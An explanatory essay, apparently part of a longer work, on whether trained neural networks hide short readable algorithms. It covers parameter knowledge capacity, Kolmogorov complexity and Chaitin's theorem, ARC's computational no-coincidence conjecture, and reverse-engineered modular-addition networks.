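Some critics, including Yudkowsky, blame neural networks' huge grids of weights for making them hard to explain, and would prefer to build AI from more legible parts. The pseudonymous blogger 1a3orn replies in *Giant (In)scrutable Matrices* (2023) that the difficulty comes from the subject matter. People can write about anything, real or imaginary, so a model that predicts all human writing has to represent a great deal of the world. 1a3orn considers it obvious that no other kind of model that predicted text as well as GPT-4 would be simpler.

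A system that knows tires are usually black must store that fact somewhere, along with exceptions, such as that black tires stop looking black when they are muddy. If programmers type all such facts into the source code, the code becomes enormous. If the program learns them, its source code can be short and clear, as the code that trained GPT-3 was, but the facts end up in whatever the program has learned. Making the model much smaller would not solve the problem, because a model with 175,000 parameters, a millionth as many as GPT-3, would have fewer than nine for each of the 20,000 words that an average adult knows.

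1a3orn predicts that such models will be very hard to interpret at first, but is not pessimistic about understanding them. The post gives the example of the astronomer Tycho Brahe's tables of planetary positions, which might have looked hopeless in 1600 but which Johannes Kepler used to discover the laws of planetary motion. Kepler succeeded because every row of the tables reflected the same few regularities. He could not have found a law in a telephone directory of the same length, because its entries share no such regularities. A language model presumably resembles both the tables and the directory to some extent, so it helps to know how much directory-like information it could store.

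### Counting the bits in 8 billion weights

Allen-Zhu and Li measured this in *Physics of Language Models* (2024) by training networks on the biographies of up to 20 million invented people. A computer chose most of the facts at random, so the researchers knew exactly how much information there was to learn. Specifying one of 200 birth cities, for example, takes log₂ 200 ≈ 7.64 bits.

| Fact | Possible values | Bits per person |
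|---|---|---|
| Birth date | 67,200 | 16.04 |
| Birth city | 200 | 7.64 |
| University | 300 | 8.23 |
| Subject | 100 | 6.64 |
| Employer | 263 | 8.04 |
| Pronoun | 2 | 1.00 |
| City of work | fixed by the employer | 0 |
| Total | | 47.59 |

*Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (2025) repeats the test on a different kind of network and reports the same total of about 47.6 bits, not counting names.

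A rule saves space in storing each person's city of work. Everyone works where their employer has its headquarters, so a network can store one list of 263 headquarters and look up the city from a person's employer, for any number of people. The other facts follow no such rule, because a person's university reveals nothing about their birthday or anyone else's. The six independent facts can combine in about 212 trillion ways, and a code that used fewer than 47 bits for every person would have too few different messages to distinguish them all. Almost no table of coin tosses has a short description for the same reason.

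Real facts are a little more orderly. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) gives the example of the year an institution was founded. Background knowledge might narrow it down to some year since 1500, but identifying the right one among about 500 still takes around 9 bits of information that reasoning can't supply.

Allen-Zhu and Li found that their networks could store about 2 bits of knowledge per parameter when each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, and about 1 bit when it appeared 100 times. Rounding the weights to 8 bits each did not reduce this capacity, but rounding them to 4 bits reduced it to 0.7 bits per parameter. Morris and colleagues trained networks on random strings, which contain no general pattern to learn, and measured a capacity of about 3.6 bits per parameter. Storing the weights with 32 bits of precision instead of 16 raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83.

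For a model with 8 billion parameters, these rates give

8 billion × 2 = 16 billion bits, or 2 gigabytes

8 billion × 3.6 = 28.8 billion bits, or 3.6 gigabytes

The lower figure is enough to store the facts, excluding names, about 336 million invented people, roughly the population of the United States. At thirty King James Bibles per 125 million bits, the two figures correspond to about 3,800 and 6,900 Bibles. If a model were full of unrelated facts that anyone could retrieve by asking, a complete description of its behaviour would have to be at least as long as the facts themselves.

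However, these figures measure how much a model can hold, and a real model may use much of that capacity for other things. Even the higher figure is only about a two-thousandth of the 7 terabytes of training text, so the model cannot memorise most of that text. When Morris and colleagues trained networks on more and more real text, the networks memorised individual examples until they reached capacity. After that, they memorised less and began to learn general, reusable patterns. So although a network may have room for thousands of Bibles' worth of facts, its limited capacity also pushes it towards learning rules.

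### A long directory and a short instruction

A telephone directory is hard to shorten, but the instruction for using it fits in one sentence, as it did for the map program with its million stored points. So a system's procedure may still be simple, however many facts the system contains. Sutton, Lillicrap and Kording, and 1a3orn give good reasons to think that a network's content needs a long description. But their case has a serious gap if someone uses it to show that the network contains no simple algorithm, because the procedure could still be one.

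Some evidence suggests that content and procedure behave differently in language models. Li wrote a test of 1,400 factual questions, many of them obscure, and gave it to 93 models with between 135 million and 1.6 trillion parameters. Larger models scored higher, but in a comparison of 100 models with known release dates, newer models scored hardly any higher than older ones of the same size. On GPQA Diamond, a test that requires much more reasoning, scores for models of a given size rose by about 2 percentage points a month. Li concludes that better training methods can fit reasoning into fewer parameters but cannot do the same for facts.

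Li discarded questions that a weaker reference model answered correctly and a stronger one got wrong, which makes the connection between size and knowledge look stronger. The finding about reasoning also concerns only relative size. A skill that once took 70 billion parameters and now takes 7 billion is much more compact, but still far too large for a person to read.

In a directory, the instruction is clearly separate from the list. The same was true of Watson, the IBM computer that won the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011. Its knowledge was in roughly a billion documents, and separate programs searched them. *Time Capsule of Testable Human Knowledge* (2026) compares Watson with a language model of 14 billion parameters that covers a similar breadth of trivia in a single 9-gigabyte file. That model has no stored copy of its training text and no separate search program. The same weights hold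 the facts and whatever the model does to retrieve them. They could contain a short procedure, but nobody can isolate it by simply setting the facts aside.

The directory example also doesn't answer von Neumann, Marr and Wolfram, whose doubts are about the procedure itself. Protein folding is complicated because of how the parts interact, and a list of facts about proteins would not change that. Some abilities are also hard to classify as either facts or a procedure. A Go player's feeling for good positions seems to be a procedure, but if it consists of thousands of small rules with exceptions, describing it would take as much space as a directory. Researchers have found such "bags of heuristics" in language models, even for simple arithmetic.

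### Knowledge in a known format

Some people who want more legible AI find the tires example unfair, because they never expected anyone to read every fact. They hoped for a learning method that would arrange what it learns in a known format, with separate concepts that the program uses in known ways, even if there were a billion of them. One part of the system would form beliefs, another would choose actions, and a third would specify the system's aims. People could then check the aims and leave most of the beliefs unread. Training a language model doesn't produce this division, because its knowledge and its decisions depend on the same weights. Even in a divided system, an aim that mentions human beings would depend on the system's learned concept of a human being, so people would have to check that concept too.

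Wentworth (2022), in *Deep Learning Systems Are Not Less Interpretable Than Logic/Probability/Etc*, doubts that a known format helps as much as it seems to. His example is a small causal diagram in which the season affects both rain and sprinkler use, either of which can make the pavement wet, and a wet pavement is slippery. The labels make the diagram look clear, but the mathematics does not depend on them. The same diagram could show that the season affects a person's exercise and bedroom temperature, that both affect their sleep, and that sleep affects their work. If random strings replaced the labels, a reader would have little idea what the diagram was about. For Wentworth, interpretability means connecting the parts of a model with things in the world. Someone who finds a node labelled "tree" still has to check that it represents trees, just as they would with a neuron.

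A reviewer commenting below Wentworth's essay agrees with its main point but considers the title too strong. A causal model that solves a problem with 5 parameters is easier to understand than a neural network that needs 5,000, but if the model needs a trillion and the network a quadrillion, people can read neither. Even when a diagram has no labels, its designers know what an arrow means and what calculation the program performs with it, whereas in a trained network they have to discover that as well. Such a diagram would have a readable procedure but enormously long content, much like a directory. But as 1a3orn points out, people have put vast amounts of work into alternatives to large networks of simple units, and none has produced general intelligence.

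## Can mathematics settle whether a short explanation exists?

Lillicrap and Kording suggested looking for a proof that nobody can meaningfully understand a trained network. A short program that did exactly what the network does would be just as decisive in showing that it can be understood. Mathematicians have studied the lengths of shortest descriptions since the 1960s, and their theorems imply that it may be possible to prove that a particular network contains a simple algorithm, but mostly impossible to prove that it doesn't.

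### Most strings have no short description

The Kolmogorov complexity K(x) of a string of bits x is the length of the shortest program that prints it. It depends on the programming language, but the choice matters little for long strings. A Python program will run in any other language with a Python interpreter in front of it. The interpreter has the same length whatever x is, so switching languages changes K(x) by at most a fixed amount.

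There are 2ⁿ strings of n bits. A program that shortens one of them by more than 10 bits has at most n − 11 bits itself, and the number of such programs is at most

1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2ⁿ⁻¹¹ = 2ⁿ⁻¹⁰ − 1

Each program prints at most one string. So fewer than 1 in 1,024 (2¹⁰) strings have a program more than 10 bits shorter than the string itself, and fewer than 1 in a million have one more than 20 bits shorter. For the same reason, no compression software can shorten every file.

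The weights of a network are also a string. If there are 8 billion of them, at 16 bits each, the string has 128 billion bits. The count shows that a string picked by tossing coins almost certainly has no short description, but the same conclusion doesn't follow for trained weights, because they aren't picked that way. Training starts from random weights, then moves them towards the rare settings that predict well.

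That rarity guarantees a description at least somewhat shorter than the weights. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) is a small non-profit in Berkeley that looks for mathematical explanations of neural networks. Its *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026) points out that any strange property of a model lowers its Kolmogorov complexity. Suppose that only one in 2^1,000,000 settings of the weights predicts text well. A program could test the settings in order, count the successes, and stop at the one whose number it was given. That number takes a million fewer bits to write down than the weights do, though the program also has to include the test. But a million bits is less than a thousandth of one per cent of the 128 billion bits in the weights. Good settings would have to be far rarer than this before their rarity alone made a network simple, and nobody knows how rare they are.

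### What a sceptic cannot prove

A program that computed K(x), the length of the shortest program that outputs x, would settle the question, at least as far as length is concerned. But no program can compute K(x) for every x, because one that did would lead to a contradiction much like the one in the phrase "the smallest number that no phrase of under fifteen words describes", which would itself describe that number in eleven words.

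If a program of 100,000 bits could compute K(x) for every x, a slightly longer program could use it to search all strings in order and print the first one whose complexity is above a million bits. Such a string must exist, because there are too few programs of a million bits or less to print every string. But the program that printed it would be little more than 100,000 bits long, so the string's complexity could not be above a million bits, which is a contradiction.

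In the 1970s Gregory Chaitin applied this argument to proofs. Given any consistent set of axioms that is strong enough for arithmetic and whose proofs a computer can check, a program can search all possible proofs until it finds one showing that some particular string has a complexity above L bits, and then print that string. The program has to contain the axioms, the rules for checking proofs and the number L. Since writing L takes only about log₂ L bits, the program is shorter than L bits when L is large enough. No such proof can then exist, because the program would print a string that no program that short can print. So the axioms cannot prove that any specific string has a complexity above a certain fixed limit, even though all but finitely many strings do.

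The limit is low compared with the size of a modern network. Programmers have written proof checkers for standard mathematics in a few hundred lines, which suggests a limit of perhaps a hundred thousand bits. Mathematicians therefore cannot prove from the usual axioms that a particular network of 128 billion bits has no million-bit description.

Finding a short program proves that a short description exists, because anyone can run the program and compare its output with the original. A failed search proves almost nothing, since 1,024 digits of pi look like coin tosses to anyone who doesn't think of pi, even though a short program can generate them. The claim that a given network has a short description is therefore nearly impossible to refute, but that is no reason to believe it.

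The sceptic's position improves if the program has to finish quickly. This restricted question is closer to the one in dispute, because people can only use explanations they can work through in a reasonable time. A computer could in principle settle it by running every program of up to 1,000 bits for a million steps each and checking whether any printed the string. However, there are about 2 × 10³⁰¹ such programs, too many for any computer to run.

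### The recipe as a description

Every trained network can be described either by its weights or by its training code, training data and random seed, a number that fixes the starting weights and the order of the examples. For the self-taught Go network, which needed no outside data, the second description was much shorter. It can also be much shorter for a network that learns from a rule. For example, a million 32-bit weights take 32 million bits to write down. If the network learned ten-digit parity, a hundred lines of code could generate the examples and train it. At 40 characters a line and 8 bits a character, that code takes 32,000 bits, a thousandth as many as the weights.

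This recipe does not show whether the network counts the ones, like the hand-built network with ten on-off units, or stores the answers, like the one with 512 units. It is also just as short if training fails and the network gives useless answers, so its length is not evidence that training has found a simple method.

Charles Bennett, a physicist at IBM, described objects of this kind in 1988 using the concept of logical depth. An object is deep if the shortest program that produces it, and every program almost as short, takes a long time to run. A million zeros are shallow because a short program prints them quickly. A million coin tosses are usually shallow too, since the shortest program just copies out a stored list of them. Bennett's example of something more valuable was a table of the daily positions of the Moon and planets for a hundred years. It contains no more information than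 the equations of motion and the starting positions, but it saves its owner from repeating the calculation. The weights of a Go network trained by self-play save an enormous amount of calculation in the same way.

The ARC essay considers AlphaZero, a network of this type, and suggests that a full account of its structure might be a series of programs. The first would be very short and very slow, and each later one would be longer and faster. In tic-tac-toe, for example, a tiny program can play perfectly by searching all possible games, a longer one can do so with much less work by following a few rules of thumb, and the longest can simply look up the best move in a table of every position. Nobody has produced the middle programs for AlphaZero, which are the ones that would count as an explanation.

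Kolmogorov complexity also fails to separate pattern from noise. A string of coin tosses has almost the highest complexity possible, yet its only pattern is that it is random. The ARC essay draws on a refinement called sophistication, which splits a description into two parts. The first part is a program that picks out a set of strings, and the second identifies one member of that set, using bits that look random. The sophistication of a string is roughly the length of the shortest program that can serve as the first part. For the coin tosses, that program can pick out all strings of the same length, so their sophistication is close to zero. For the parity table with 20 flipped answers, the program contains the definition of parity and the number of exceptions, and the second part gives the positions of the exceptions, which are noise.

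By this measure, a network full of unrelated facts could still be simple, because the facts would count as noise, like the entries in a telephone directory. Sophistication therefore comes closer than Kolmogorov complexity to what people mean when they say there is an algorithm somewhere in the numbers. But it is hard to measure for a real network. ARC does not yet have one non-trivial example of structure in a network that it fully understands, and the essay says that continued failure to find one would be "a huge red flag".

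### Simple rules that look like noise

Encryption software routinely stretches a 256-bit key into gigabytes of output that looks random. The output has a very short description: the key and the program that stretches it. Someone who has only the output would have to search about 10⁷⁷ possible keys for the right one, with no feasible shortcut if the cipher is sound. Cryptographers have not proved that any cipher is sound in this sense. If even one is, a string can pass every practical test for randomness and still follow a simple rule.

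Indistinguishability obfuscation does something similar for programs. It rewrites a program so that it behaves exactly as before, but no efficient procedure can determine which of two equally long programs with that behaviour it came from. If someone padded the parity network that counts until it was as long as the one that stores answers, and then obfuscated both, a reader could not tell which was which, even with every weight in view. According to the ARC essay, most cryptographers believe that such obfuscation is possible. A person can thus deliberately hide a rule in a program so that finding it is infeasible.

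If the cryptographers are right, therefore, no general method can extract the simple rule from every program that contains one. But this result is about the worst case. A method that fails on a deliberately scrambled network might still work on an ordinary one, because training is not an attempt to hide anything.

### How complex must a good predictor be?

In *Is There an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (2006), Shane Legg proved a theorem that seems to support the sceptic. It concerns predictors, which are programs that read a sequence of binary digits one at a time and predict the next digit. A predictor learns a sequence if it eventually stops making mistakes. Legg showed that a predictor that can learn every sequence of complexity up to n must itself have a complexity of roughly n or more.

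For any predictor, the proof constructs a sequence by always choosing the digit that the predictor does not guess, so the predictor is wrong every time. A program that prints this sequence needs only a copy of the predictor and a few extra lines, so the sequence is hardly more complex than the predictor. For example, a predictor of 10,000 bits must fail on some sequence that a program of little more than 10,000 bits can print.

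Although no short program can predict everything well, a short program can predict some very complex sequences well. A sequence that starts with a million coin tosses and continues with zeros forever has a complexity of about a million bits, but a predictor that always guesses zero makes no mistakes after the tosses end. Legg's theorem also sets no minimum length for a program that predicts human writing, because the theorem relies on sequences built to contradict the predictor, and people don't write that way.

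Legg also showed that mathematicians cannot prove how powerful the most powerful predictors are. A proof that a particular predictor could learn every sequence up to a high complexity would also prove that the predictor was complex, and Chaitin's theorem rules out proofs of complexity above a fixed level.

### No coincidence without a reason

The most ambitious attempt to argue that explanations exist starts from a principle proposed by the mathematician Timothy Gowers, that if something in mathematics looks like an outrageous coincidence, there is a reason for it. The Alignment Research Center's *A computational no-coincidence principle* (2025) gives the example of pi. Nobody has proved that the digit 3 makes up 10% of the digits of pi in the long run, but if it made up 11%, mathematicians would expect to find out why. An argument that made clear why 3 should be more common would be enough,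 even if it wasn't a proof.

A trained network can also look like an outrageous coincidence, because random weights almost never predict text well. ARC believes that there must be a reason here too. Eric Neyman of ARC made that belief precise enough to be true or false by stating it as a conjecture about circuits, which are simpler than networks.

Take a circuit that turns 3n binary digits into 3n binary digits. It consists of small gates, and each gate is reversible, meaning that its output determines its input. Call the circuit special if no input that ends in n zeros gives an output that ends in n zeros. There are 2²ⁿ inputs that end in n zeros. If the circuit scrambles its inputs like a random shuffle, each of them has a chance of about 2⁻ⁿ of producing an output with the same ending. The chance that none of them does is

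(1 − 2⁻ⁿ) to the power 2²ⁿ ≈ e to the power −2ⁿ

For n = 20, about 1.1 trillion inputs end in 20 zeros, and by chance roughly a million of them should give outputs that do too. The chance that none do is about 1 in 10⁴⁵⁵'³⁹¹. The random circuits Neyman suggests would have 400 layers of 20 gates, and there are at most about 10⁶⁹'⁶¹² of them, far too few for even one to have no such inputs by luck.

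Yet special circuits do exist. A circuit that flips every digit is one, because it turns zeros at the end into ones. Anybody can see why it is special, and the conjecture is that every special circuit has a reason that someone could write down. More exactly, there is a checking program that receives a circuit and a piece of advice about it, and that runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the circuit's size. It meets two conditions:

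- For every special circuit, there is some advice of polynomial length that makes the program accept.
- For 99% of random circuits, no advice makes the program accept.

The advice serves as the explanation, and the 99% condition stops the program from accepting everything. Neyman first tried a simpler property, that a circuit outputs 1 for every input. That version did not work because the program could ignore the advice and test a few random inputs instead, and because many random circuits give the same output for nearly every input.

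### Why 99% and not 100%

If the program had to reject every circuit that is not special, the conjecture would be equivalent to the statement NP = coNP. NP contains the yes-or-no questions for which every "yes" answer has a short proof that a computer can check quickly, and coNP contains those for which every "no" answer has one. Whether a circuit is special is a coNP question, because a single input with the wrong output proves that the circuit is not special.

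Deciding whether a reversible circuit is special is also one of the hardest problems in coNP. For any logical formula with n variables, we can build a reversible circuit that leaves its last n digits alone if the first n digits satisfy the formula, and flips them otherwise. The circuit is special exactly when nothing satisfies the formula. So if every special circuit had a short, reliable proof that it is special, every formula without a solution would have a short, reliable proof that it has none. Most complexity theorists doubt that such proofs always exist.

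With the 99% figure, the advice does not have to be a proof. Suppose a circuit leaves its first n digits unchanged and scrambles the other 2n like a random shuffle. The same calculation as before now gives a chance of about 1/e, or 37%, that the circuit is special. The checking program may be unable to tell which of these circuits are special, but it can accept all of them on the advice that the first n digits pass through unchanged, because very few random circuits have that feature. This advice explains why the circuit could easily be special but does not prove that it is.

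### A reason as long as the network

For n = 20, writing down one of Neyman's circuits takes about 231,000 bits. Neyman thinks the advice probably needs to grow only slightly faster than the circuit. Advice of that length would be tiny compared with a table of the circuit's 1.1 trillion inputs and their outputs, but it could easily be longer than the circuit. It would therefore count as short in complexity theory, where the comparison is with the table, but might not in the dispute about hidden algorithms, where the comparison has to be with the weights.

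*Competing with sampling* (2025), from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), explicitly allows an explanation to be as long as the network and as incomprehensible to people. The explanation is meant for an algorithm, which uses it to estimate the network's average output at least as accurately as running the network on random inputs for the same amount of time would. ARC chose this goal because it wants to estimate the risk of failures that are too rare to turn up in tests. If three independent conditions each hold once in a million cases and a disaster requires all three, the disaster has a chance of 1 in 10¹⁸. Finding that out by testing would take about 10¹⁸ runs, but about three million are enough for someone who knows how the conditions combine.

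*Competing with sampling* also gives an example of a result that can be only partly explained. A circuit with 100 binary inputs outputs 1 in 49% of cases, although a rough calculation predicts 50%. Only the first ten inputs matter and, by pure chance, 49% of their 1,024 combinations give 1. The explanation is that the other 90 inputs have no effect, but nothing explains the 49% itself, and an algorithm has to try all 1,024 combinations to find it.

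The conjecture therefore strengthens the claim that a system works for some reason by adding that an efficient program could check that reason. It does not support the idea that the reason can be stated briefly or that a person could understand it, and ARC expects that in general people will not understand it.

### Will anyone prove it?

If NP equals coNP, a checking program exists that never makes a mistake, and the conjecture is true. Disproving the conjecture would therefore also prove that NP and coNP differ, and hence that P does not equal NP, which would settle the best-known open problem in computer science. *Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* (2025) draws this conclusion, though its author leans towards thinking the conjecture false. The paper also shows that, under an additional assumption, the 99% can be raised as close as one likes to the full share of circuits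 that are not special, but this makes the checking program slower.

Neyman suspects that the conjecture, if true, cannot be proved from the standard axioms of mathematics, because they probably cannot rule out that some circuit is special by chance. He thinks researchers could still find a checking program that very likely works.

Circuits may also be a poor guide to neural networks. In *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*, Dunbar and Aaronson (2025) worked out which random networks could replace the circuits. The property is only surprising if a network's outputs for different inputs are nearly independent. They found that very wide networks meet this condition exactly when the function that each unit applies to its total is nonlinear and averages zero over normally distributed inputs. The common choice, which replaces negative totals with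 zero, has a positive average. The network's responses to different inputs therefore become more alike with each layer, much as Fink's random logical operations drifted towards "always true". Subtracting the function's average, 1/√(2π) ≈ 0.4, corrects this.

In the paper's version of the conjecture, a network is special if no input makes all n of its outputs negative at once. The formal statement gives the network only n binary inputs, which seems to be a mistake. The expected number of inputs that make every output negative would then be 2ⁿ × 2⁻ⁿ = 1, and about 37% of random networks would be special by chance. In Aaronson's *Theory and AI Alignment* (2025), the network has 2n binary inputs, which makes the property as rare as it is for circuits.

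Dunbar and Aaronson take no position on whether the conjecture is true, but Aaronson writes that he is sceptical. He suspects that when a network has the unlikely property, the reason will usually be "totally inscrutable". If he is right, a network can have the property without any reason that even a computer could check efficiently. No one has yet proved or disproved either version of the conjecture, and both concern random circuits or networks, so neither applies directly to trained ones.

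### From random networks to trained ones

ARC has made more progress on estimating what networks do. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) estimated the average output of networks with random weights without running any inputs through them. Their method describes the activity in each layer by its averages, correlations and some finer statistics, and uses the weights to calculate how these change in the next layer. They proved that, for sufficiently wide networks and high accuracy, this is faster than sampling by a factor equal to the width. In tests on networks with four hidden layers of 256 units, it outperformed sampling over a wide range of amounts of computation, sometimes by a factor of more than 100.

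These networks have learned nothing, so they contained no algorithm to find. Wu and colleagues leave trained networks as an open problem and expect that a solution will probably need access to the training process as well as the finished weights. Access to training would also be a way around obfuscation, since an observer could record each piece of structure as it appeared.

A full record of training would be far longer than the network, and we may not always be able to compute a short digest to replace it. Aaronson offers a possible example based on the RSA encryption scheme. Let N be the product of two secret primes, let a very long number x stand for the training history, and let the "trained model" be the remainder when bˣ is divided by N, for some fixed b. Someone who knows x can easily calculate the remainder for cˣ with any other c. There is a short digest of x that would work just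 as well, but nobody knows how to compute it without finding the two primes.

Paul Christiano, who has returned to ARC as its executive director, separates whether an explanation exists from how hard it is to find. *Returning to ARC* (Christiano, 2026) points out that anyone can measure how often the language model GPT-5.6 solves a simple kind of mathematics problem, but nobody can work out that rate from its weights. Christiano thinks it very likely that everything a computer does, including this, has a good explanation in ARC's sense. He gives less than even odds that finding the explanation is not much harder than training the model was.

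## Which opaque networks turned out to run a readable algorithm?

Researchers have reverse-engineered several small trained networks and found a short algorithm in each. The best-studied examples do modular arithmetic, in which numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock.

### Sums that wrap around

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a small network to add modulo 113. This is like adding hours on a clock, where eight hours after seven o'clock is three o'clock, except that the count starts again after 113 numbers instead of 12. The network was a transformer, the type behind today's language models, in which attention layers carry information from one position in the input to another. Its dimensions imply about 226,000 weights.

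The network trained on 30% of the 113 × 113 = 12,769 pairs of numbers. Each number was given to it as an arbitrary symbol, so nothing in the input showed that 8 comes after 7. The network soon got every training example right but did badly on the other pairs. Its accuracy on those pairs rose to nearly 100% only after about 10,000 passes through the training data. Researchers call this late jump from memorising to generalising "grokking".

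By then the network could add almost 9,000 pairs it had never seen, which it could not have done by memorising answers. Nanda and colleagues recorded how activity inside the network changed as the input numbers ran from 0 to 112, and found that it rose and fell in regular waves. A Fourier transform, which splits a signal into waves of different frequencies, can find 56 distinct frequencies in a sequence of 113 numbers. Only six were prominent in the embedding, the list of values the network uses to represent each number, and the later layers made significant use of only five.

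Such a wave gives each number a place on a circle. At frequency k, the number a sits at an angle of 360° × ka/113, and the network stores the cosine and sine of that angle, which are the point's coordinates. The network adds two numbers by adding their angles.

On a clock face, neighbouring numbers are 30° apart, so 7 is at 210° and 8 is at 240°. Together they make 450°, which is a full turn plus 90°, and 90° is the position of 3. The network has coordinates and not angles, so it needs two identities from school trigonometry:

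cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y

sin(x + y) = sin x cos y + cos x sin y

For 210° and 240°, these give

cos: (−0.866)(−0.5) − (−0.5)(−0.866) = 0

sin: (−0.5)(−0.5) + (−0.866)(−0.866) = 0.25 + 0.75 = 1

The point with coordinates 0 and 1 is at 90°, as it should be.

The network then scores every possible answer by the cosine of the angle between that answer and the computed point. On the clock face, 3 scores 1, but its neighbours 2 and 4 score 0.866, so a little noise could produce the wrong answer. Adding scores from a second circle, on which neighbouring numbers are 150° apart, widens the gap. On that circle 3 again scores 1, while 2 and 4 score −0.866. The total is 2 for 3 and 0 for its neighbours, and the closest rivals are now 1 and 5, with a total of 1. The network trained by Nanda and colleagues did the same with five circles, whose scores all peak at the correct answer and largely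 cancel elsewhere.

### Removing everything else

The waves might have been a by-product of some other method. To check, Nanda and colleagues replaced parts of the network with what their account predicted and measured the loss, which is lower when the network gives more probability to the right answers. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the output made the loss much worse. Removing everything except the five frequencies lowered the loss by 70%, which suggests that the rest was mostly noise.

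The researchers also fitted a formula with one cosine for each of the five frequencies. It accounted for 95% of the variance in the network's output scores, and replacing the scores with the formula lowered the loss. Of the 512 neurons in the middle layer, 433 closely followed a simple expression in the sines and cosines of a single frequency. When they replaced the neurons with these expressions, the loss rose by 3% and the accuracy did not change.

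This is about as clear a success as the hidden-algorithm claim has had. The network learned to use trigonometry without anyone programming it in, and its method can be described in half a page. Listing which five of the 56 frequencies it used takes only 22 bits. Nanda and colleagues discovered the mechanism that produces the network's behaviour. The behaviour itself has an even shorter description, "add the numbers and take the remainder", which anyone could have given without examining the network's internals.

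They also tracked how that mechanism developed. For the first 1,400 passes, the network memorised answers and made no use of the five frequencies. Over the next 8,000, it gradually built the circular method, but its results on new pairs hardly changed. Those results improved only when weight decay, a part of training that keeps shrinking the weights, removed the memorised answers. For thousands of passes, a network that failed its tests already contained much of a simple algorithm alongside the memorised answers. Without weight decay or something similar, the networks never made this improvement on new pairs.

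### Clocks and pizzas

Within months, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) reported in *The Clock and the Pizza* that similar networks could add in a different way. They called the first method the Clock and the new one the Pizza. The Clock has to multiply the coordinates of one number by those of the other, which attention can do. They also trained transformers with fixed attention, which could only add the two points together.

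The Pizza method takes the point halfway between the two numbers. On a clock face, 7 and 8 add up to 3, and their midpoint lies inside the circle at 225°. The numbers 1 and 2 also add up to 3, and their midpoint is opposite, at 45°. All pairs with the same sum have midpoints on one line through the centre, so the network only has to find the right line, or the right pair of opposite pizza slices. Doubling the angle identifies the line, because twice 225° and twice 45° both come to 90° after removing full turns.

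The method fails for numbers on opposite sides of the circle. On a clock face, the midpoint of 2 and 8 is the centre, and so is the midpoint of 3 and 9, although the sums differ. Zhong and colleagues used sums modulo 59, where no two numbers are exactly opposite, but nearly opposite pairs still caused errors. A Pizza network got 32.8% of sums right when they left it only one circle, and 91.4% with three. More circles help because numbers that are nearly opposite on one circle are usually not opposite on another.

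The formulas make the difference testable. For one circle, with w the angle between neighbouring numbers, the score for answer c is

Clock: cos(w(a + b − c))

Pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

In the Pizza formula, the score of the right answer depends on how far apart the two numbers are. For single circles isolated from a network with fixed attention, the Pizza formula accounted for about 99% of the variance in the scores and the Clock formula for about 75%. As the strength of attention was varied from fixed to normal, the networks switched fairly sharply from Pizza to Clock, at a point that depended on their width, and some seemed to combine the two. So near-identical networks trained on the same task can contain different readable algorithms.

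### Rectangles under a curve

Neither account explained how the middle layer of neurons turned its known inputs into its known outputs. Researchers had checked that step by running every pair of numbers. *Modular addition without black-boxes* set out to explain it in networks with fixed attention, where the neurons have to double the angle of the midpoint.

Each neuron responds most strongly to midpoints in one direction, and its effect on the answers follows a wave whose starting angle is almost exactly twice that direction. The directions are spread fairly evenly around the circle. Adding up the neurons therefore resembles a method for estimating the area under a curve, in which people add up many thin rectangles. The area the neurons estimate is

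∫ max(0, cos(m + φ)) × cos(z + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(2m − z)

Here m is the angle of the midpoint, z is the angle of a possible answer, and φ goes once around the circle. For 7 + 8 on a clock face, m is 225° and the answer 3 has z = 90°, so 2m − z is 360° and the cosine is at its maximum. Each neuron contributes one rectangle, and together the neurons double the angle m.

In the main network, the rectangles came within 3% to 5% of the exact area. The researchers could also calculate a limit on the error directly from the weights, without trying every pair of numbers, but that limit was much looser, at 48% to 70%. They think the gap exists because they don't fully understand how errors in neighbouring rectangles cancel. They also trained 150 more networks with different random starting points. In 100 of the 151 networks, every neuron used the same main frequency for its input and output, and in those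 100 the rectangles were usually accurate to within 10%.

A network's outputs can suggest the wrong algorithm. The main network used the Pizza mechanism, but the Clock formula fitted its overall scores better, accounting for 98% of the variance against 86%. This was because each neuron also had a weaker second wave, usually at twice the main frequency. The second wave raised the right answer's score when the two numbers were nearly opposite, where the Pizza method is weak. The Pizza description was good enough to identify the algorithm, but it left out this second wave, which made the algorithm work better.

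### One algorithm behind the variants?

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that the variants all carry out the same, more abstract algorithm. It resembles the Chinese remainder theorem, which shows how to recover a number from its remainders. For example, a whole number below 91 that leaves remainder 3 when divided by 7 and remainder 10 when divided by 13 must be 10. Each remainder leaves a set of candidates, and the answer is the only number in every set.

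The theorem doesn't apply to 59 or 113, because these primes can't be split into smaller factors. But a neuron that follows a wave is active for some answers and not others, so it also picks out a set of candidates, though the set has no sharp boundary. Neurons with other frequencies pick out other sets. McCracken and colleagues prove that, if each neuron follows a single wave, the number of frequencies needed for one answer to stand out clearly grows only with the logarithm of the modulus. They found this slow growth in several kinds of network. When the modulus was 66, which has smaller factors, networks tended to use frequencies that divide it exactly.

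The proposal explains why a handful of frequencies is enough and, unlike earlier accounts, covers networks with several layers. But its description of the algorithm is general enough to cover the variants partly because it leaves out the steps on which they differ. McCracken and colleagues also write that they don't know why networks with one hidden layer and no learned embedding use about half as many frequencies as there are numbers, while those with a learned embedding use only a few.

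The same group then questioned whether trained networks ever learn the Clock. In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) trained hundreds of networks and grouped the neurons by frequency. In both Clock and Pizza networks, the totals arriving at a group formed a flat disc, as they would if the network had added the two points together. This was true even of a network that Zhong and colleagues had published as an example of the Clock. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues conclude that the Clock is possible in theory but "does not occur naturally in practice". The two example networks that Zhong and colleagues published are not identical, because their scores differed greatly in how much they depended on the distance between the numbers. But they may still use the same method and differ only in degree.

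Everyone in this dispute agrees that the network represents numbers as points on circles and that its output waves peak at the right sum. But three years after researchers first described the network as fully reverse-engineered, there is still disagreement about how it gets from the circles to the waves.

### Why training finds the waves

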